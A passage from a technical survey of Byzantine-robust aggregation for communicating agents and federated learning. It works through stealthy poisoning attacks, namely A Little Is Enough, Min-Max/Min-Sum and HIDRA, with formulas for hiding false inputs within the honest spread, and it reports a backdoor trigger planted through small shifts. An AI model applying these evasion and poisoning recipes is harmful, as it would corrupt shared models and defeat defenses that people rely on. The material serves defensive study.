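The soft-medoid earned the highest average reward, both without an attack and when an attacker altered one agent's shared parameters to lead a neighbor toward a bad policy. The proof that sharing does not increase the team's total error assumes that the same parameters are best for every agent, which is the exact form of the similarity premise. Bhowmick and colleagues also note that if this premise fails and the inputs all lie far apart, the medoid can be far from any sensible center, because it has to be one of the inputs.

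However, their network was a weak test of robustness because half of the agents had only one neighbor. With two inputs, the total distances are equal, so the soft-medoid gives each input a weight of one half and is the same as the mean.

Cao and Lai, in *MMPG*, apply the geometric median to policy gradients, which a central controller uses to update one policy that all the agents share. Their convergence proof requires most agents' gradients, after scaling by the number of agents, to lie close to the gradient for the whole team. This is reasonable if all the agents have the same loss function, but the model lets each agent have its own, and then collecting more experience removes only the sampling noise, not the real differences between agents. In their test, five agents each had to reach a different landmark, and two of the five were attackers that sent reversed or random gradients. The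 geometric median still earned more reward than ordinary aggregation, but because these attacks were crude, the result is little evidence of how the median handles real differences between agents.

In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Panagou (2026) criticize trimming even in this favorable setting. Their agents share an environment but have private rewards. Each agent estimates the team's value and reward functions and exchanges the parameters with its neighbors until all the agents' estimates agree. If every agent trims independently, agent A may keep B's parameters while B discards A's. The averaging weights then no longer balance across the team, so some agents' rewards can count for more than others' in the final estimate. Trimming also keeps false values that fall within the accepted range, and the resulting bias prevents the team from reaching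 the solution it would have found without an attack.

Lee and Panagou's method compares several copies of one message. Each agent sends its parameters to its neighbors, and the neighbors relay what they received. A receiver accepts a teammate's parameters only if enough identical copies arrive by different routes. Suppose an attacker can alter at most two transmissions per time step, and two agents have five routes between them. At least three true copies arrive and at most two false ones, so requiring three identical copies lets the receiver accept the true parameters and reject false ones. Lee and Panagou proved that the agents then converge to exactly the same parameters as they would without an attack.

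This approach doesn't need the similarity premise, because it never compares one sender with another. A lone scout's warning would pass, since all its true copies match. But the guarantee assumes that every agent is honest and that the attacker controls only the links between them. If an attacker hijacked the scout itself, its lie would pass too, because all the copies would match. The proof also covers only linear functions and requires an unusually regular network. With the numbers above, any two agents must have either at least five routes between them, counting a direct link, or none.

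### Mixing messages before aggregation

If honest messages differ too much for a median to work well, a receiver can first make them more alike. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed bucketing, which shuffles the messages at random, divides them into groups of s, averages each group and applies a robust rule, such as the median, to the averages. The expected squared distance between two honest averages is smaller than that between two honest messages by a factor of s. But a malicious message corrupts its group's average, so the malicious share of the inputs can grow by up to the same factor.

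This drawback is serious in a small team. Splitting nine messages into groups of two gives four pairs and one single. Two malicious senders can spoil two of these five groups, which raises their share from 22% to 40%. With groups of three, they can spoil two of the three groups, and the median fails. If three of the nine senders are malicious, the median can fail even with pairs, because they can spoil three of the five groups.

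When bucketing is possible, it helps with split teams. For the five reports of +1 and four of −1, about 95% of shuffles into pairs give a median of 0, which is close to the mean of 0.11. The rest still give 1. In the digit experiment without attackers, groups of two raised the coordinate-wise median from 80.4% to 95.6% accuracy and the geometric median from 82.6% to 97.3%.

Allouah and colleagues object that the benefit exists only on average. An unlucky shuffle that groups similar messages together leaves the averages as far apart as the messages were, and an attacker can do the most harm in such rounds. This matters more for a receiver than for a server, because a server has later rounds to make up for a bad one.

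Their alternative, nearest-neighbor mixing, is deterministic. It replaces each message with the average of the n − f messages closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. In the split team, with f = 2, every +1 becomes 3/7 and every −1 becomes −1/7, so the median drops from 1 to about 0.43.

Allouah and colleagues compared both methods on digit recognition with 17 workers whose data differed greatly, four of them malicious. The table shows each combination's lowest accuracy across five attacks, in percent. Plain averaging without attackers reached 98.0%.

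| Aggregator | Alone | After bucketing | After nearest-neighbor mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |

Mixing was the best choice for every rule by this measure, while bucketing made the geometric median's worst case worse. The theory behind mixing is less encouraging for small teams. If a rule has coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient of at most

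$$\kappa' = \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

When two of 100 messages are malicious, this combination lowers the median's bound from 4.2 to 0.84, but when two of nine are malicious, it raises the bound from 7.84 to about 20. The theorem improves on the median's guarantee only when at most one message in eleven is malicious, though the combination may still do better in practice when more are.

Neither method can recover the scout's report. After mixing, the scout's 1 becomes 1/7, the other eight messages stay at 0, and the median is 0. The floor still applies to both combinations.

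### Putting messages in a common frame

Honest messages sometimes differ only in how the senders express the same information. Suppose three teammates stand at positions 0, 10 and 20 along a road and each reports where an obstacle is relative to itself. An obstacle at position 15 produces the reports 15, 5 and −5, and their median of 5 is correct only for a receiver at position 10. If each sender first adds its own position, all three reports become 15, and the median works as intended.

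A designer can let teammates send "not seen" instead of 0, so that the receiver takes the median only over those who saw the junction. The scout's warning then gets through, but so does any lie about a place that nobody else can see, because the median of one report is that report. This fix also requires entries with a known meaning, which the entries of a learned message embedding don't have.

### Medians of actions

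Teammates who see different things may still send messages that support the same decision. One may see a blocked road to the south and another a clear road to the north, and both messages support going north. Ablated Message Ensemble, a method by Sun and colleagues, uses this by aggregating suggested actions instead of messages. During training, the policy learns to act on its own observations and k randomly chosen messages. After deployment, the agent runs that policy on every group of k messages. It then takes the most common action if the actions are discrete, or the median of each entry of the action vector if they are continuous.

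For continuous actions, the guarantee requires that more than half of the groups contain no malicious message:

$$\binom{n-f}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{n}{k}.$$

With nine messages and two malicious, 21 of the 36 pairs are entirely honest, so k = 2 works. For k = 3, only 35 of 84 groups are honest, which is too few. When most groups are honest, each entry of the final action lies within the range of values from the honest groups. For discrete actions, the winner must get more votes than the number of groups with a malicious member, which means at least 16 of the 36 votes when k = 2. The agent can check this count at every step.

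Suppose any pair that includes a scout's warning votes to brake. One scout appears in only 8 of the 36 pairs, so the agent drives on. Three scouts appear in 21 pairs, enough to make the agent brake, whereas a median of the messages would need five scouts. Three liars could also control the majority of pairs in the same way.

Sun and colleagues therefore still assume similarity, but between the actions that honest messages suggest rather than between the messages themselves. They rely on the messages overlapping enough for this to hold. Their example is a car for which some messages suggest 40 miles per hour and others 50, so 45 is also safe. For steering, however, the median can be unsafe. If half of the 36 pairs suggest passing an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the median action is to drive straight into it.

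Small groups also limit what the policy can combine, since it uses at most k messages at a time. In the food-collecting game, larger groups brought more reward when there were no attackers, but they also made attacks more damaging. With k = 2, agents earned about as much under one or two attackers as under none.

### When the plain mean is more robust

If honest messages differ widely and lies can't be extreme, a robust rule may do more harm than the attack. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for distributed training. The malicious workers in this setting follow the protocol but hold data with false labels. For example, a user who marks spam as legitimate mail gives a spam filter false labels.

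Let ξ be the largest distance of an honest input from the honest average, and let A be the largest distance of a malicious input from that same average. The deviations of the honest inputs sum to zero, so only the malicious ones contribute to the mean's error:

$$\lVert \bar m - \bar m_H\rVert = \frac{1}{n}\Big\lVert\sum_{i\notin H}(m_i-\bar m_H)\Big\rVert \le \frac{f}{n}A .$$

A robust rule instead has an error of at most ρξ, where ρ depends on the rule. Peng and colleagues showed that if ρ is below 1, it must be at least f/(n − 2f), the same floor as before. With nine messages, two of them malicious, the mean's error is at most 0.22A, and no robust rule can guarantee an error below 0.4ξ. The mean therefore has the better guarantee whenever A is less than 1.8ξ.

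Given seven zeros and two ones, the mean is 0.22 and every robust rule returns 0. If the ones are honest, the right answer is 0.29, so the mean is off by only 0.06 and the robust rules are off by 0.29. If the ones are lies, the robust rules are exactly right and the mean is off by 0.22.

For training, Peng and colleagues proved that no algorithm that treats all workers alike can improve on the mean by more than a constant factor when A is smaller than ξ. They tested this with ten workers, one of which had false labels. When the workers held random samples of handwritten digits, a simple classifier did noticeably worse with the mean than with the robust rules. When each worker held a single digit, the mean was the most accurate. It was also the most accurate with neural networks on data divided this way, including on a set of color photographs, while the trimmed mean failed.

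The result depends on the bound A. In the running example with reports capped at 10, A is 5 and ξ is 0.3, and the mean's error is 1.11 while the median's is 0.1. For agents whose encoders keep every entry between −1 and 1, the mean could have the smaller error if honest messages already fill most of that range. But the workers in these experiments only had wrong labels, whereas a malicious sender can choose the most harmful message that the range allows.

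## False messages that stay within the honest spread

A report of 100 among distances near 5 is easy to spot. A receiver could note who sent it and stop listening to that teammate, so an attacker who wants to keep its place in the team has to send messages that look ordinary. A false message m is stealthy if it lies no further from the honest average than the most distant honest message does:

$$\lVert m - \bar m_H\rVert \le \max_{i\in H}\lVert m_i-\bar m_H\rVert .$$

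In the running example, the honest average is 5.0 and the farthest honest reports are 0.3 from it, so any false report from 4.7 to 5.3 is stealthy.

### What hiding costs the attacker

If the attacker sends two reports of 5.3 instead of 100, the nine reports in order are 4.7, 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.3 and 5.3. The median is still 5.1. The trimmed mean with b = 2 drops 4.7, 4.8 and two of the 5.3s, and the remaining five still average 5.1. Two false reports can't cause an error larger than 0.1 under either rule, so the reports of 5.3 do as much damage as the reports of 100.

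Moving the false reports from 100 to 5.3 even increases Krum's error. With them at 100, Krum chose between 4.9 and 5.1. With them at 5.3, the report of 5.2 has the lowest score, 0.08, because the three false reports are so close to it. Krum picks 5.2, which is an honest report but has an error of 0.2.

The plain mean drops from 26.1 to about 5.07, which is closer to the truth than the median or the trimmed mean. With two malicious messages among nine, stealthy messages always stay within the range where the mean has the better guarantee in Peng and colleagues' comparison. But if the receiver switched to the mean, the attacker could go back to sending 100. The attacker doesn't need to know which rule the receiver uses, because one report of 5.3 and one of 100 keep the median and the trimmed mean at 5.1 and move the mean to 15.6, although the report of 100 exposes its sender as malicious.

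A hidden lie can do more damage when honest reports are more spread out. With honest reports from −25 to 35, two false reports of 35 cause the same error of 10 in the median as two reports of 100 did. In *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) make the same observation about training, where an attack can hide more easily when honest updates vary more. An attacker can therefore hide larger lies among teammates who see different things than among teammates who all measure the same distance.

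### A Little Is Enough

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack on distributed training that keeps false inputs within the honest spread. The attack shifts every parameter by an amount just small enough for the false inputs to end up in the middle of the sorted values.

The attacker starts by estimating the honest mean μ and standard deviation σ of each entry. Next it counts how many honest inputs it needs on its side. A majority of n inputs is ⌊n/2 + 1⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, and the attacker already controls f of them. It therefore needs

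$$s = \left\lfloor \tfrac{n}{2}+1 \right\rfloor - f$$

honest values that lie further out than its own. Özfatura and colleagues call them "supporters". If honest values follow a normal distribution, a share Φ(z) of them lies below μ + zσ, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The attacker takes the largest z that should still leave s supporters above it,

$$z = \max\left\{z : \Phi(z) < \frac{n-f-s}{n-f}\right\},$$

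and every malicious sender transmits μ + zσ, or μ − zσ to push the other way.

For nine messages with two malicious, s is 3 and the fraction is 4/7, so z is about 0.18. The honest standard deviation in the running example is 0.2, so both malicious teammates report about 5.04. The supporters are 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, and the median becomes 5.04. With four malicious senders, one supporter is enough, the fraction is 4/5, and z rises to about 0.84. (The preprint by Baruch and colleagues divides by n instead of n − f, which gives 0.43 and 1.22. The version above, which *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (2022) also uses, fits the argument better because supporters can only come from the honest inputs.)

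A report of 5.04 does less harm here than one of 5.3, but the smaller shift is more useful to an attacker when messages are vectors. A message that took the most extreme honest value in every entry would usually lie further out than any honest message, since no honest message is extreme in every entry, and Krum could reject it. A message at μ + zσ has a squared distance from the honest average of z² times the honest variance, summed over entries. At least one honest message has a squared distance no smaller than that variance, so the false message is stealthy for any z up to 1, however many entries it has.

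The attacker needs to know only μ and σ, not the aggregation rule. Baruch and colleagues argue that it can estimate both from the data of the workers it controls, if they are a representative sample. A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) objected that the paper did not say whether the malicious workers in the tests could see everyone's data. Two hijacked teammates are a poor sample. If their own sensors read 4.9 and 5.0, they would estimate a mean of 4.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and would send 4.96, which is below the true average they meant to exceed. But in teams that broadcast every message, a hijacked teammate also receives the honest messages and can compute μ and σ from those of the previous time step.

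Baruch and colleagues tested the attack with 51 workers on a model that classified small color photographs. Its accuracy was 59.6% without an attack. When a fifth of the workers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation, the model lost 66% of its original accuracy with Krum, 45% with a version of the trimmed mean that keeps the values nearest the median, and 28% with the plain mean. The drop was smallest with the plain mean because averaging dilutes the shift among the honest workers. With Krum, the model lost a third of its accuracy when only 5% of the workers were malicious.

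These shifts are larger than the formula allows. For 12 malicious workers among 51, the formula gives a z of about 0.36, or 0.60 in the preprint's version, but the tests used 1.0 on photographs and 1.5 on handwritten digits. So the results show that robust rules let such shifts through, but they don't confirm the formula. Later papers often set z without it. *FedSECA* (2024) found the computed value ineffective in its setting and set z just above 1, and *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (2022) searches for the most damaging value in every round.

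A shift of 0.2 standard deviations was enough to plant a backdoor, which makes a model give a chosen answer whenever its input contains a certain mark. Twelve of the 51 workers trained a digit classifier to read any image with a bright square in its corner as a zero. With either Krum or the trimmed mean, the backdoor worked on every marked image, and accuracy on ordinary digits fell by less than one percentage point. With the plain mean, it worked on 36.9% of marked images.

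### Small errors that reverse a direction

The guarantees for the median and Krum limit the distance between the aggregate and the honest average, but an aggregate close to that average can still point the opposite way. Training makes progress only if the aggregate points broadly the same way as the true gradient, meaning that their inner product is not negative. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) make the aggregate point the wrong way by having malicious workers send the honest average multiplied by a negative number. The attack gets easier late in training, when the true gradient is small compared with the noise.

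Xie and colleagues give an example for Krum with nine inputs, three of them malicious. The honest inputs are 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average about 0.22, and the malicious ones are all −0.1. Krum returns −0.1 because the malicious inputs are identical and two honest ones are close by. −0.1 is slightly outside the honest spread, but three inputs of −0.06 are stealthy, and Krum selects those too. For the median, they proved that if honest inputs outnumber malicious ones by just one, the attacker can give an entry of the median the wrong sign on average whenever the entry's true value is smaller than $\sigma/\sqrt{n-f-1}$. With four malicious inputs among nine, that threshold is half the honest standard deviation.

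In their tests with 25 workers, the median failed when 12 workers sent a reversed average. Krum failed when 11 workers sent a short reversed vector, but withstood one ten times as long as the honest average. Blanchard and colleagues had also tested Krum against a reversed gradient, but had made it so long that Krum could easily discard it.

### Searching for the largest hidden shift

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, tailored the attack to the aggregation rule. In each round, their attacker works out whether each parameter would rise or fall without an attack, then looks for the false inputs that push the aggregate furthest the other way. For the median and the trimmed mean, if the parameter would fall, the best solution is to make every malicious value exceed the largest honest one, by any amount. For Krum, the attacker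 tries smaller and smaller shifts until Krum selects the false input.

In a test with 100 workers, 20 of them malicious, the attack raised a digit classifier's error rate from 11% to 77% with Krum, from 6% to 23% with the trimmed mean and from 6% to 32% with the median. An attacker who saw only its own workers' data still raised the error rates to 75%, 14% and 28%, respectively. The error rates barely changed when the malicious workers sent random values from the same distribution as ordinary updates. To do damage, false inputs that look ordinary must also push consistently in a harmful direction.

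Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, made stealth an explicit constraint, so that the attacker doesn't need to know the rule. It starts at the honest average, picks a harmful direction, such as the opposite of that average, and moves along it as far as a limit allows. In their Min-Max attack, the false input may be no further from any honest input than the two most distant honest inputs are from each other. Their Min-Sum attack limits the sum of squared distances to all the honest inputs, which may not exceed the largest such sum for an honest input. For any message m,

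$$\sum_{i\in H}\lVert m-m_i\rVert^2 = (n-f)\,\lVert m-\bar m_H\rVert^2+\sum_{i\in H}\lVert m_i-\bar m_H\rVert^2 ,$$

and the last term does not depend on m. The Min-Sum limit is therefore identical to the definition of a stealthy message. In the running example, both attacks allow any report from 4.7 to 5.3.

The table gives their results for 50 participants, a fifth of them malicious, who trained a model to classify color photographs. The attacker knew the honest updates. The last four columns give the loss of accuracy in percentage points, and the final column is for an attack that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr optimized against the aggregation rule in use.

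| Aggregator | Accuracy without attack (%) | A Little Is Enough | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Optimized for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 | 43.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 | 45.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 65.5 | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 | 40.9 |

Against the median, the Min-Sum attacker did nearly as much damage as an attacker who knew the aggregation rule and had no distance limit. Krum was the only rule under which staying within the limit made the attack much less damaging. The damage also depends heavily on the task. On handwritten digits, none of these attacks lowered the median's accuracy by more than 4.4 points.

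### Learned messages between vehicles

The attacks described so far corrupt training, but in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked networks that were already trained and that exchange learned messages. In their driving test, each vehicle encodes a simulated laser scan as a feature map, a grid of learned numbers, and sends it to the others. The receiver uses a network that averages the incoming maps to locate objects on the road. Its score is the average precision of its detections, where 100 is perfect.

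The attacker may change each entry of its true message by at most 0.1. This limit is measured from the sender's own true message, whereas a stealthy message is defined relative to the honest average. The receiver can't check the limit because it never sees the true message. The attacker knows the receiver's network and changes its message in whichever direction most disrupts the detections.

The table shows the scores with one attacker for the original network and for a version that replaces its means with medians. The number of vehicles includes the attacker.

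| Vehicles | Mean, no attack | Mean, attacked | Median, no attack | Median, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | 82.1 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 67.7 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 90.8 | 86.3 |

With two vehicles, changes of 0.1 left the receiver able to detect almost nothing. With six, the attack lowered the original network's score by about 17 points, because each additional honest message reduces the attacker's share of the average. Adding attackers made the attack stronger. Among four vehicles, two cooperating attackers lowered the score to 28.3 and three lowered it to 12.1. When the attackers chose their changes independently, the scores were 39.0 and 24.3.

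Under attack, the median did better than the mean, unlike in the running example. Without an attack, it scored two to three points lower than the mean when there were four or six vehicles. The median may have done better under attack because honest maps agreed closely in many entries, so false messages could shift it only slightly. The attack may also have been weaker against the median, because it took only one gradient step per frame and a median passes a gradient back only to the inputs it selects. An attacker with more computing time might reduce the median's advantage.

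Tu and colleagues also trained the original network on attacked messages. With four vehicles and one attacker, this restored the score to 90.0. The same network's score fell to 75.3 with three attackers, so the defense depends on training against at least as many attackers as will appear.

### From many training rounds to one decision

A single aggregation uses the same arithmetic for updates and messages, so shifts in separate entries add up in both cases. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023) analyze this weakness of coordinate-wise rules in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*.

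The accuracy losses in the training experiments don't transfer so easily, because they come from shifts the attacker repeats over hundreds of rounds. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that attacks were generally weaker when the server drew only 10 of the 50 participants in each round. Their best attack on the trimmed mean then lowered accuracy by 14.0 points instead of 45.8. They attribute the general drop to rounds in which the server happened to pick few malicious participants. Even for federated learning, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, caution that the real impact on production systems is not fully understood.

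If a receiver acts on a single aggregate, the attack shifts its input only once, unless the receiver's recurrent state carries the error forward. Suppose a car brakes when the combined distance is below some threshold. With a threshold of 5.05, it would brake at the honest average of 5.0 but keep driving at the attacked median of 5.1. With a threshold of 4 or 6, the attack would not change its decision. A stealthy message is therefore dangerous in a single pass only when the receiver is already close to a different decision, though the results of Tu and colleagues suggest that some small change to the inputs is often enough to alter the decision of a neural network with thousands of them.

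Finding that direction is harder for messages than for updates. An attacker on training can reverse the honest average, because all participants share a model in which every parameter has a fixed role. The entries of a message embedding have no such publicly known meaning. Random changes of up to 0.1 had no effect on the vehicles' detections. Changes that Tu and colleagues computed on a separately trained copy of the network had little effect, lowering the score with two vehicles only from 82.2 to 81.3. The score fell to 72.5 when they trained the copy to produce messages that resembled intercepted ones. An attacker who knows only the spread of the honest messages can therefore send false messages that stay within it, but may not know which ones would do damage.

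Having few teammates also makes the formula for z less reliable, because it assumes a normal distribution. Seven honest messages rarely look normally distributed, and they never do in the entry for a hazard at a junction, where one scout sends 1 and everyone else sends 0. That entry also allows a lie unlike any of the training attacks. If the scout is malicious, it can send 0. Its message then matches every honest message, so its distance from the honest average is zero, and the receiver drives into the blocked road. No limit on the distance between messages can prevent this, because the scout causes harm by failing to report the hazard.

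## What changes when messages are long learned vectors

The distance reports in the running example are single numbers, but a message embedding may have 64 or 256 entries. An attacker can then cause an error that is small in every entry but large overall. Two results on how much this hurts the coordinate-wise median are both correct, but only one depends on d, the number of entries, because they compare the error with different measures of honest spread. Allouah and colleagues give the median a coefficient κ that depends on n and f but not on d. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, note that the error of the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median can reach at least the order of σ√(εd), where ε is the malicious share.

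### Total variance and variance in one direction

The coefficient κ multiplies the total variance, which is the sum of the variances of all the entries. Zhu and colleagues' σ² is instead the largest variance in any single direction. To find the variance in a direction, project every message onto a line and take the variance of the resulting numbers. (In terms of the covariance matrix, the total variance is the trace and the largest variance in one direction is the top eigenvalue.)

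Suppose the d entries of an honest message vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. The variance is then 1 in every direction, but the total variance is d. For nine messages with two malicious, κ is 7.84, so the median's error is at most 2.8 times the square root of the total variance. This bound is 2.8 for a single number, 22.4 for 64 entries and 44.8 for 256. The coefficient stays at 2.8 because the total variance already grows with d. If the bound is written in terms of σ, which stays at 1, it needs an explicit factor of √d.

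The size of an attack's effect also depends on whether it is measured per entry or by the length of the whole shift. If the attack shifts each of the aggregate's d entries by z standard deviations of the honest messages, the squared length of the shift is dz² in those units, so its length is z√d.

| Entries | Length of the shift | Relative to the square root of the total variance | Relative to the honest standard deviation in the shift's direction |
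|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z | z | z |
| 64 | 8z | z | 8z |
| 256 | 16z | z | 16z |

*A Little Is Enough* prescribes a z of 0.18 for nine messages, which gives the shift a length of 1.4 for vectors with 64 entries and 2.9 for vectors with 256.

These factors of 8 and 16 assume independent entries, but the entries of a learned embedding are often correlated. In general, the factor is the square root of the ratio of the total variance to the largest variance in any one direction. For example, if honest messages with 256 entries vary equally in only four directions, the factor is 2.

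Some √d factors come only from loose proofs. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* bounds the error by a coefficient times the largest distance between two honest inputs. For nine messages of 64 entries, two of them malicious, its coefficient for the median is about 3.4, and Allouah and colleagues lowered it to 1.98 for messages of any length. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* derives a factor of √d for the median and calls it a known limitation of coordinate-wise rules, but the paper's own bound for single numbers leads to a result without √d. That bound limits the error in each entry to a constant times the average honest deviation in that entry. Because the length of an average of vectors never exceeds the average of their lengths, the error of the whole message is at most the same constant times the average length of the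 honest deviations.

### Why a false message's length does not expose it

In one dimension, many honest reports lie close to the average, but in many dimensions almost all of them lie in a thin shell some distance from it. If a message has 64 independent, normally distributed entries with variance 1, its squared distance from the true mean averages 64, with a standard deviation of about 11, so the distance itself is nearly always between 6.5 and 9.5. With 256 entries, the distance is about 16 and varies by the same amount.

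A false message that exceeds the mean by 1 in each of 64 entries is at distance 8 from it, in the middle of the shell where honest messages lie. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) describes this as the hard case for any defense that discards distant points. If two of nine teammates send such a message, the median rises by about 0.33 in an average entry, for a total shift of about 2.7 with 64 entries and 5.3 with 256. The plain mean shifts less, by about 1.8 with 64 entries and 3.6 with 256.

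How much of this shift matters depends on the policy. Its first layer computes weighted sums of the aggregate's entries, and each weighted sum measures the aggregate along one direction. Take weights $w_k$ whose squares add up to 1, so that a single honest message changes the sum by about 1. If an attacker shifts each entry by z up or down at random, the sum typically changes by only z, because most of the changes cancel. A white-box attacker can match the sign of each shift to the sign of its weight, and the sum then changes by

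$$z\sum_{k=1}^{d}\lvert w_k\rvert \;\le\; z\sqrt d .$$

The change reaches this limit when all weights have the same size. For normally distributed weights, it is about 80% of the limit, or 6.4z with 64 entries and 12.8z with 256. This may be why random changes had no effect on the vehicles that Tu and colleagues attacked, while computed changes of the same size left them almost blind.

### Distance-based rules have the same weakness

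Krum and the medoid compare whole messages by distance. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) points out that a distance cannot distinguish a small disagreement in every entry from a large one in a single entry. Two honest messages with 64 entries have a squared distance of about 128, because both contain noise. If both malicious teammates send the true mean in 63 entries and miss it by 7 in the last, their squared distance from an honest message is about 64 + 49 = 113. The malicious messages are then closer to the honest messages than the honest messages are to each other, so Krum and the medoid will usually select a malicious one. The error an attacker can hide in that one entry grows with the square root of the number of entries. The coordinate-wise median would limit the damage there to about a third of a standard deviation.

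The paper's remedy, Bulyan, combines the two approaches by running Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f messages and then, in each entry, averaging the n − 4f values nearest the median. This prevents a large error in any single entry, but small errors in many entries can still add up. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 messages, so a receiver with nine could tolerate only one malicious sender.

The geometric median has a dimension problem too. At the point with the smallest total distance, every message pulls with the same force however far away it is. Suppose seven honest messages each lie at distance r from their average, and two malicious ones lie together in a direction at right angles to all the honest deviations. As the output moves a distance t toward the malicious pair, the honest messages pull mostly sideways, and those pulls cancel. Only a fraction $t/\sqrt{r^2+t^2}$ of each honest pull points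 backward. The forces balance when

$$\frac{7t}{\sqrt{r^2+t^2}} = 2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t=\frac{2r}{\sqrt{45}}\approx 0.3\,r .$$

This shift is 2.4 when r is 8 and 4.8 when r is 16. The malicious pair needs to be only slightly farther out than that, well inside the honest shell. The guarantee for the geometric median in *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* also weakens as the number of entries, d, grows, because it ensures that the output points broadly the right way only if the true vector's norm exceeds a multiple of √d. With nine inputs of 64 entries each, two of them malicious, that norm must be about 59 times the standard deviation of one entry.

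### Spectral filtering

The false messages in these examples do leave a trace. If two senders shift their messages in the same direction, the variance in that direction goes up, even when no message is unusually long. Spectral filtering searches for such a direction in four steps:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of all the messages and find the direction of largest variance.
2. If the variance in that direction is below a threshold ξ, return the average of the messages.
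3. Otherwise, remove or down-weight the messages that lie farthest out along that direction.
4. Repeat with the messages that are left.

If a share ε of the messages lies a distance L from the rest in one direction, it moves the average by εL and adds ε(1 − ε)L² to the variance. The filter tolerates no variance above ξ, so the shift satisfies

$$\varepsilon L \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon\,\xi}{1-\varepsilon}} ,$$

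which does not contain d. Anderson and Phillips date the first fast methods with such guarantees to 2016. Earlier ones either lost a factor of √d or took time exponential in d. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, then reduced the amount of data required and tested the approach on real data.

*Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares the rules for training with N machines that hold k data points each, when a fraction α of the machines is malicious. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

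| Rule | Error due to the attacker | Other error | Assumption about honest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | $\alpha\sqrt{d}/\sqrt{k}$ | $d/\sqrt{kN}+\sqrt{d}/k$ | Limited variance and skewness in each entry |
| Trimmed mean | $\alpha d/\sqrt{k}$ | $d/\sqrt{kN}$ | Extreme values exponentially rare in each entry |
| Spectral filtering | $\sqrt{\alpha}/\sqrt{k}$ | $\sqrt{d}/\sqrt{kN}$ | Extreme values as rare as under a normal distribution, in every direction |
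| Lower limit for any rule | $\alpha/\sqrt{k}$ | $\sqrt{d}/\sqrt{kN}$ | |

The filter from Zhu and colleagues requires only a limit on the variance in every direction, and the error due to the attacker still does not depend on d. But the defender must know that limit in advance, because it determines ξ. A server can estimate it from clean data. For a receiver, however, the spread of honest messages changes with what its teammates see, so a threshold that suits an empty road may be far too low for a busy junction.

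### An attack on filters that work in blocks

The standard way to find the direction of largest variance takes time proportional to d³, which is too slow for a neural network with millions of parameters. Practical filters therefore cut each update into blocks, often of 1,000 entries, and filter each block separately. Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack called HIDRA for this arrangement. In every block, the malicious participants send the honest average shifted toward zero as far as they can while keeping the variance below ξ, so the filter removes none of them. Errors in different blocks are at right angles to each other, so c blocks multiply the length of the total error by √c. With blocks of a fixed size, the error therefore grows with √d again. A model with 320,000 parameters has 320 blocks of 1,000 entries, which makes the total error about 18 times as long as the error in one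 block.

Choudhary and colleagues tested the HIDRA attack with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. The accuracy of a digit classifier protected by filtering fell from 94% to 7%. Accuracy fell by 70 percentage points on images of clothing and by 62 on color photographs, whereas earlier attacks lowered it by less than 5 points. When the attackers saw only the data of the participants they controlled, accuracy fell by 86 points on digits, 65 on clothing and 26 on photographs. Choudhary and colleagues concede that HIDRA is not stealthy and that a defense built to recognize its pattern could detect it.

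The attack on blocks doesn't carry over to message embeddings, because their 256 entries fit in a single block. Computing time isn't an obstacle either, since with nine messages the receiver can find the same variances from a nine-by-nine table of inner products. But HIDRA also reaches the theoretical limit within one block. The tested filters set ξ to √20 times the expected honest variance. In a large team with two ninths of its members malicious, that setting would let the attackers shift the average by about one honest standard deviation in a direction of their choice.

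### Nine messages are too few for a filter

A filter needs an estimate of how honest messages vary in every direction, and nine messages are too few to provide one. Anderson and Phillips note that the theory assumes a number of inputs on the order of d/ε², where d is the number of entries in each message and ε is the fraction of messages that are malicious. With d = 64 and ε = 2/9, that is about 1,300 messages, ignoring constants.

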